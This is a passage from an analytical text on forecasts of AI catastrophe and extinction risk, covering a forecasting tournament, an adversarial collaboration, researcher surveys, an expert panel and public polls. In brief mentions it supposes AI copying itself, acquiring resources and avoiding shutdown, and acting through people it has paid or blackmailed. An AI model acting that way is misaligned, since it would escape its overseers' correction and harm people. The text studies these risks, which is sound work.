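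The organisers looked for experts in risk organisations, university departments and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Two analysts independently classified the applicants by their publications and work history. If they disagreed, a third person decided after a group discussion. The result was a mix of well-published AI researchers, graduate students and think-tank staff. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning.

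Participants in the four-stage tournament began with their own forecasts, then worked in teams to revise them and write up the main arguments on each side. The organisers gave prizes for persuasive arguments, but they could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which Tetlock co-wrote, proposes a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Each participant gives a forecast and also predicts what the experts and the superforecasters will say, and the most accurate predictions of others' forecasts score highest. This rewards people for knowing what others believe, which is a good sign of accuracy only if the others are roughly right.

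### What the two groups predicted

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. Catastrophe again means the death of more than 10% of humanity, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 survivors.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

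Dividing each group's median probability of AI extinction by its median for AI catastrophe suggests that experts thought about one AI catastrophe in four would end in extinction, and superforecasters about one in six. The groups therefore disagreed mostly about how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, whereas for engineered pathogens they disagreed mostly about how likely a catastrophe was to lead to extinction.

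Timing was part of the disagreement. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound change. The table gives the median probabilities of extinction.

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 2% | 0.225% |
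| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 7% | 3% |

The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. For the period to 2200, it was just over twice as high. These comparisons are rough because only 21 to 23 AI experts answered and the survey defined extinction less precisely than the tournament had.

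Knowledge of AI may not be the main reason for the experts' higher estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks. Learning something alarming about AI is no obvious reason to think nuclear war more likely. A pessimistic temperament or a general belief, such as that governments handle new dangers badly, would raise all three estimates.

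Participants with better reciprocal scores, which measured how well they predicted others' answers, gave lower estimates of every risk. The top fifth of AI experts by this score gave a median estimate of 3% for an AI catastrophe, compared with 12% for AI experts overall. But this is weak evidence for the lower figure. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, and they are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' answers. The experts who knew what superforecasters thought may also have been the ones who already agreed with them.

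The organisers asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 extra researchers, among the risks. Despite their different estimates, both gave AI the largest share. When dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on such risks, superforecasters ended up giving slightly more priority to nuclear weapons than to AI.

### Who took part

About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good, and many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk. The experts may have learned something from this work, but people usually choose it because they already think the danger is serious.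 The experts' 12% estimate is therefore a poor guide to the views of AI researchers in general. Later surveys have covered many more of those researchers.

Dropout may have made the sample even less typical. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Superforecasters enter forecasting tournaments as a hobby or a job, but a busy academic needs an unusual reason to spend months debating catastrophic risks with strangers. The reader suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so perhaps to the idea that AI will destroy humanity. This is a guess, since nobody tested the participants' personalities.

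The superforecasters were not a random sample of good forecasters either. Another commenter listed some forecasters who had done well in the blogger Scott Alexander's prediction contests, including Samotsvety, a small forecasting team, and Metaculus, whose users had competed with the disease modellers in 2020. Both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter, who also gave higher estimates, warned that the list was short and that some of these forecasters belong to the same social circles. Still, the list shows that not everyone with a strong forecasting record thinks the risk is very low.

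### Percentages and odds

The wording of a question can affect the answers more than the choice of whom to ask. In a separate survey of the public, the median probability of human extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in odds, it was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. The two versions also gave different examples of how to answer, and the odds version may have drawn attention to very rare events. Either way, most of these people cannot have had a definite probability in mind before they saw the question.

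An institute staff member, replying in a personal capacity, thought the wording had probably affected tournament participants less, because many experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader who had raised the problem answered that even a much weaker effect would matter. If asking for odds had lowered the experts' median only a hundredfold, their estimate of the probability of extinction would have been 0.03% instead of 3%.

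The wording of the questions is a better explanation for the level of the estimates than for the gap between the groups, since everyone in the tournament answered the same questions. Everyone also received the same reading, which listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%. The experts' median estimate for extinction was fairly close to 5%, while the superforecasters' was not. The list may have influenced experts more than superforecasters, or some experts may already have agreed with it, since the earlier estimates came largely from their own community.

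### Why few people changed their minds

If two people are reasoning well and trust each other's honesty, learning that they disagree should bring their estimates closer together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that supported their existing views, and did so more freely when nobody could prove them wrong for decades. The researchers note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

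The first observation could arise without bias, since someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it greatly surpasses human abilities would give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second is harder to explain without bias, and suggests that some of the worried participants had mostly discussed AI with people who shared their concern.

The format did not help. Participants complained of waiting days for replies, hastily written notes and too many questions to cover. McCluskey thought the discussion should have focused on a few points, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was more of the hype that had disappointed people before, and McCluskey could not get them to look closely enough to see why someone might disagree. The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released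 ChatGPT.

### Eleven concerned and eleven sceptical participants

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a second attempt in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The organisers expected the eleven concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers, to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. The foundation Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants.

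The organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap between their views doesn't show how far apart experts and superforecasters usually are. In this study, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They argued on an online forum and took part in about 35 moderated video calls, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

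Even this small change had little to do with the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. Only one cited a point about evidence, which was the rate at which other species had died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one changed an estimate to correct a typing error.

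Rosenberg and colleagues tested four possible explanations for the disagreement: the two groups had not understood each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they had different views of the world that went beyond AI.

At the end of the 2023 study, each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. The sceptics knew that a wide range of goals might lead an AI to seek power, and the concerned participants knew that killing everyone would be difficult. This is evidence against the explanation some readers of the tournament's results had thought most likely, that the two sides misunderstood each other. Scott Alexander, for example, suspected that many superforecasters had never properly encountered the arguments for AI extinction. There may still have been a deeper misunderstanding, since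 people can repeat an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. A few participants still thought the other side had misunderstood them.

### How to score a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on more than 30 of them, nearly all with answers due by 2030. To find the best cruxes, the researchers measured how much each answer would reduce a person's uncertainty.

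In their example, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe and a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will have shown that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it has, her estimate of a catastrophe will rise to 28%, and if it has not, it will fall to 15.7%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must equal her current 20%, because if she expected the news to raise her estimate on average, she should have raised it already.

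If someone gives an event probability p, their uncertainty is −p × ln p − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p). This is zero when they are certain and highest at 50%. Alice's uncertainty is now 0.500. It would rise to 0.593 if AI showed these abilities and fall to 0.435 if it did not. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.490. Resolving the crux would therefore reduce her uncertainty by about 2% on average, which would have put it among the concerned group's better cruxes.

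As with the forecasts of human-caused epidemics, a low starting estimate limits how far any likely event can raise it. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to news that would raise it to 1%.

The researchers also measured how much each crux would reduce the disagreement between a sceptic and a concerned participant. The best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The table shows how this would affect the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael.

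| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of existential catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that it finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

The researchers averaged the two people's odds to get a shared 22% chance that METR would find these abilities. At that probability, the expected gap in 2030 is about 21.7 percentage points, one point smaller than now. On their preferred logarithmic measure, the disagreement is expected to shrink by 5.35%.

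This 5% comes entirely from Yael and Blake's disagreement about what METR will find. The expected gap in 2030 is the same as today's if we use Yael's estimate of 31.5%, and about 20.9 points if we use Blake's 15%. Blake thus expects Yael to become less worried, while Yael expects no change on average. The crux would narrow the gap mainly by reassuring Yael if METR found nothing, and the gap would widen if METR did find these abilities.

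No question did much better, perhaps because people can learn only so much about 2100 from events before 2030. Each group's best crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030. For the concerned participants, it was whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend, would halve their own estimates. The median sceptic said this would make no difference to them.

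Some popular topics in the AI debate were poor cruxes. Learning whether AI would speed up American economic growth to 4% a year by 2030 would not have changed the median participant's estimate of the risk in either group. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight of lower risk and four of neither. Some thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, and others that people could control powerful AI.

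The participants may also have been bad at predicting their own reactions. The researchers asked them to imagine that AI had killed people in two separate events, the second worse than the first. With ten minutes to think, the median concerned participant said this would mean a 37% risk of existential catastrophe. With an hour, the median answer was 17%, so events that had first raised the estimate now lowered it. The concerned participants had also expected new AI policies to affect their estimates very little, yet several lowered their estimates that spring because of governments' growing interest. If people cannot reliably predict how they would respond to an event, the 5% may be too high or too low.

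### The next thousand years

The two groups were much closer when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harm. These harms, all caused by AI, included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
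| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row shows the total risk over a thousand years, which is 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up to exactly 100%. The concerned participants placed nearly all of the risk in this century, while the sceptics placed most of it later. Many sceptics did not think of themselves as unconcerned. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

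The near agreement comes partly from grouping very different outcomes together. For this century, the median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause human extinction, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%. But the sceptics gave a slightly higher chance, 4% compared with 2%, that people would misuse AI in a way that greatly reduced human well-being. The two groups may have given similar totals while worrying about different things. Also, nobody has shown any skill at forecasting a thousand years ahead.

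Some of the disagreement about this century comes from how hard it would be to kill everyone. At the start of the study, the concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe was 250 times the sceptics'. For AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, a factor of 32.

Both groups expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

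Sceptics expected such a long delay partly because they thought the last few per cent of tasks might take far longer than the rest, as with self-driving cars, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. The median sceptic also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Concerned participants replied that an AI could act through people it had paid or blackmailed, and that AI able to do research would speed up its own development.

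The groups also disagreed about which side had the burden of proof. Sceptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed the things that must go right for it to survive. With five conditions and a 50% chance for each, the first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives 97%. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations. The concerned participants thought past technologies were a poor comparison for something more intelligent than people, and preferred to compare AI with the arrival of humans, after which many large animals died out. Nothing the participants could check about AI by 2030 would settle which comparison is better.

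The researchers also report in their online summary that the sceptics tended to spend longer on each question and to meet deadlines more often, so the groups may have differed in personality as well. Any such difference could have come from how the organisers recruited them.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate on those questions. Both did far better than educated members of the public.

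The groups did differ on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of progress. Three were standard language-model tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general academic knowledge (MMLU) and comprehension of long texts (QuALITY). The fourth was the year AI would first reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

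| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times more probable under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters'. But all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so it is safer to count them as one result that was about 2.5 times more probable under the experts' forecasts.

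The groups' forecasts of spending on AI were also low. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, superforecasters expected the cost of the most expensive training run to grow by 6–11% a year, and a broader group of experts expected 6–20%. Epoch, an organisation that tracks AI development, estimated 34–91%.

The experts may have been more accurate than the superforecasters on AI because they expected faster change, not because they had special insight. Climate experts also expected faster change than the superforecasters did, but climate technology progressed more slowly than either group expected, so the experts were further off. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 60 times as much carbon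 dioxide from the air as they actually did, while the superforecasters expected 32 times as much.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. As with the 1997 forecasts of nuclear war, a low estimate scores well until the event happens. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, as it had for Covid-19, but did not beat the rule that current trends would continue.

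The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. It found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their long-run forecasts for any of the risks, including AI. With 169 people, however, chance can produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction, and 38 questions give only a rough measure of each person's skill. The test could have missed a weak relationship, but a strong one is unlikely.

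The errors about AI progress are a reason for superforecasters to raise their estimates of AI risk, and their answers to a conditional question suggest by how much. When they assumed AGI by 2070, their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. AI experts gave 6% on the same assumption, so a large gap would have remained even if recent progress had convinced superforecasters that AGI would arrive by then. The rest of the disagreement is about what very capable AI would do and how well people would control it, which better forecasts of test scores cannot settle.

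More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has said so, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he has not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought he was unlikely to say it.

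## AI catastrophe: laboratory staff, academic researchers, safety specialists and the public

Surveys since the 2022 tournament have reached thousands of AI researchers, along with safety specialists and the public. In September 2026, several current and former employees of the leading AI companies publicly gave their views. The resulting estimates range from 2% to more than 25%, but most can't be compared directly because they are answers to such different questions.

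### The surveys since 2023

The best-known estimate dates from autumn 2023, when the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in journals. It asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0 to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*), so the median describes very few of the individual researchers.

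O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed a larger group for *What are AI researchers worried about?* in June and July 2024. They emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies. They asked people what one thing about AI worried them most, rather than asking for a probability, and only 3% named existential risk. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the replies they analysed came from 4.3% of the people they emailed. Nobody knows whether worried researchers were more or less likely to answer.

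Several smaller surveys followed. In a 2025 study, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with the main ideas of AI safety and how concerned they were. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in repeated rounds, in which 272 international experts rated 24 risks. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the risk questions in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a September 2026 poll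 of the American public.

| Who answered | When | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 published AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, at any time | Median 5% |
| 4,260 authors of AI papers | June–July 2024 | The one thing about AI that worries you most | 3% named existential risk |
| 111 AI experts | Published 2025 | Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% agreed |
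| 272 AI experts | Late 2025 | Each of 24 risks causes, for example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years | Over 10% for 18 of the 24 |
| 59 leaders in existential risk and AI safety | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
| LEAP's experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
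| American adults | September 2026 | AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk |

### Differences that come from the question

The 5% and the 3% can be consistent, though people on both sides of the AI debate quote them as a contradiction between two surveys of the same profession. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance, and thinks AI is already spreading large amounts of false information during elections, could sensibly name misinformation as the greater worry. The free-text answers were also scattered, and the most common, malicious use, came from only 11% of respondents. A further 4% named alignment and control, which many safety specialists would count as the same concern as existential risk.

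O'Donovan and his co-authors object to the 2023 survey's wording and argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the answer, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. They also note that the organisation that ran the survey focuses on existential risk.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the result does not depend on one phrasing. The survey used four versions of the question, and the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. This is some evidence against the charge that the question was loaded. However, researchers gave the same median for extinction within 100 years as for extinction at any time. The 10% was for extinction caused by people's inability to control AI, which cannot be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way. Different people answered these versions, so nobody contradicted themselves,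 but the pattern suggests that many respondents picked a small round number that felt right and did not adjust it to the details of the question.

The Delphi study used a much lower threshold for catastrophe than LEAP did. If its 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one such catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. The risks overlap heavily, so the experts' answers don't imply a figure anywhere near that high. But even one risk at 10% is ten times the 1% that LEAP's experts gave for an AI catastrophe by 2030 under rapid progress. Both groups can be right, because the Delphi study asked about a million deaths or a large financial loss, while LEAP asked about 800 million deaths. The financial threshold is especially easy to reach. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and five years at that rate would exceed $100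 billion. An expert who attributed most of those losses to AI could count them as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

Wording does not so easily explain the gap between the published researchers' 5% and the safety leaders' 25%, because both questions covered extinction and permanent disempowerment. The leaders were asked about a shorter period, which should have lowered their answers. But some of them read "disempowerment" loosely, which may have raised their answers, whereas the 2023 question required it to be as severe as extinction. One leader put the probability of extinction below 10% and thought most of the danger was that humanity would lose control of its future. AI also advanced a great deal between autumn 2023 and February 2026, which may explain part of the gap.

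Much of the remaining difference is due to who answered, as with the tournament's experts. The 59 respondents also include only people who agreed to have their answers published. Even so, their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

Selection alone might change such a figure considerably. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University answered an adapted version of the 2023 question before a talk on the subject. Their median was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers'. The paper attributes the difference partly to the kind of person who attends such an event, though the organisers had also changed the wording, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and asked more than two years later.

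Researchers' opinions may also have shifted since 2023. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. This is a policy preference that someone could hold whether they put the risk at 2% or 25%, so we can't tell from it whether the median estimate is still 5%.

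Kauk also put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers mostly reflect what people have written, so they shouldn't be counted as agreement among a new group of insiders.

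### Does knowing more about AI safety raise concern?

In Field's survey of 111 experts, the least concerned were also the least familiar with AI safety. Only 21% of all respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. People who worry about AI would naturally conclude that many researchers are calm because they have never heard the arguments.

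People may also read about the dangers because they already worry about them. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate these explanations. The follow-up to the tournament comes closer. Its sceptics learned to state the concerned side's arguments accurately, yet their median estimate barely rose. The organisers had chosen them for their scepticism, so an ordinary AI researcher might be easier to persuade. But unfamiliarity seems unlikely to account for most of the gap.

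Researchers take the risks of AI in general seriously. O'Donovan and his colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and others, which found that 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. This may be why researchers' answers are so easy to misquote, since a scientist who expects both will sound optimistic in some surveys and pessimistic in others.

### LEAP's forecasts in 2026

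LEAP's ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It used the tournament's definition of catastrophe and asked experts to imagine two worlds. In the one with slow AI progress, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the one with rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| AI causes a catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
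|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert's estimate varies by a factor of five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030, depending on how fast AI is assumed to progress. Two experts who agree on how dangerous powerful AI would be could therefore give estimates that differ severalfold because one expects it sooner. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether a catastrophe would ever grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to force governments to act first.

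An expert's overall estimate should fall between these two columns, depending on how likely they think rapid progress is. Yet even the 10% for rapid progress is below the 12% that the tournament's experts gave in 2022 without assuming anything about progress. AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, which should have raised estimates. The most likely explanation is that LEAP recruited a broader range of experts, including economists and people in industry. The median for slow progress, 2%, is almost the same as the tournament superforecasters' 2.13%.

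Superforecasters think smaller AI disasters are more likely than experts do, the reverse of the expected pattern. In LEAP, the median superforecaster gave a 70% probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that such an event would happen by 2031 if it happened at all, which implies overall probabilities of roughly 16% and 18% respectively.

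The two groups have also moved closer together on how much they expect AI to change the world. In the panel's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, participants repeated a forecast from the summer of 2025 of AI's effect on society by 2040. They used a ten-point scale on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the averages for people who answered both times.

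| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved in nine months, mostly because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. The two groups' forecasts for artificial general intelligence are now also close. Both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

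The institute's summary of the ninth survey gives catastrophe medians only for the experts, so it doesn't show whether they and the superforecasters now agree about the danger as well as the date. In the tournament, AI experts gave extinction six times the superforecasters' probability even when both groups assumed that powerful AI would arrive by 2070. Agreeing on the date would therefore narrow the gap in catastrophe estimates without closing it, unless the superforecasters have also changed their minds about what such AI would do.

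One of LEAP's forecasts looked too low before the survey closed. METR, an AI testing organisation, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the eighth survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In less than three weeks, the record had passed the public's forecast and made more than 80% of the gain the experts expected by the end of the year.

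The same experts expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks in about 2030. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from the Mythos result, and a single model had just doubled the record. As in the tournament, everyone seems to have underestimated AI's progress, although this time the superforecasters gave an earlier date than the experts, 2028.

### The public gives lower numbers and worries more

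Members of the public gave AI the lowest chance of causing a major harm event, about half the superforecasters' figure, and expected it to change society least. On almost every other measure, however, the public is the most concerned of the three groups.

In LEAP, 42% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Superforecasters were the most likely to expect a positive effect, and also the most confident that AI would cause a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. These views are compatible. Cars, for example, kill over a million people a year, but few countries would give them up.

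British data show a similar split. O'Donovan and his colleagues found that 9% of AI researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an earlier government survey. Both groups considered disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime the three most likely harms. But more than a third of the public, and under 1% of researchers, thought AI could not improve people's lives at all. Public opposition to AI therefore comes at least as much from low expectations of its benefits as from fear of disaster.

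*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. Between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, depending on the poll and its wording. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises a poll from the same year in which eight in ten respondents wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. The finding that two-thirds of Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity is harder to interpret, because "moderate" could mean 1% to one person and 40% to another, and because the poll appeared about a week after the AI industry's most widely read warnings to date.

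### The warnings of September 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement warned of "a real risk" that automated AI research would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, but it gave no probabilities. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing this research.

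On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he accused Anthropic of racing to superintelligence because it believed it was the only responsible company. His post had over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Current and former colleagues replied, many in support.

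The claims varied more than the headlines suggested. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces many of the posts, and Chivers (2026) quotes Paul Christiano's in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

| Who | Position | Claim | Time frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Had just left Anthropic | People building AI believe it could kill everyone | By the end of the decade |
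| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | The chance that AI kills all humans is above 10% | Within the next decade |
| Paul Christiano | Former head of alignment at OpenAI, just appointed to its board | "Meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control | "The very near term" |
| Jason Wolfe | Technical staff at OpenAI | Has no probability for extinction, but humanity will need luck to avoid all the bad outcomes | None |

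Coxon was describing what his colleagues believe, and "could" is compatible with almost any probability. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, but "the next decade" runs to 2036, several years past the end of the 2020s. Christiano described a loss of control, and said in another post that "most people could die" if it happened. Readers could easily merge these three different events, each on a different schedule, into a prediction that everyone would be dead by 2030.

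Hubinger's estimate is still far above those of the LEAP forecasting panel. It amounts to about a 1% chance per year that every human dies. Even under rapid progress, LEAP's median expert gave a 5% chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2050. In a BBC interview that week, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton also gave a high figure, calling 10% a reasonable estimate for extinction. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave at least 10% and called it "ridiculously high".

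It is hard to tell how typical such views are inside the companies. Anna Wang, of Anthropic and formerly Google DeepMind, described the concern as common among peers, and Alex Turner, who left DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers there shared it. Both are well placed to report what their colleagues say, but people tend to work and talk with those who think as they do. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% also has little reason to answer a viral post. The 1,171 signatures show that concern extends well beyond a few individuals, but the companies employ many times that number, and signing the statement involved a much weaker commitment than putting the probability of extinction at 10%.

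Several of the people who spoke out were also specialists in AI safety. Hubinger leads a safety team, and Turner wrote that his job had been to think about how to prevent such a disaster. They resemble the hazard specialists in other fields more than the engineers who ran reactors. Coxon and Pachocki are more unusual because they worked to make the models more capable, and the reactor engineers and mortgage traders who did comparable jobs mostly believed their systems were safe.

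### Do the warnings serve the companies?

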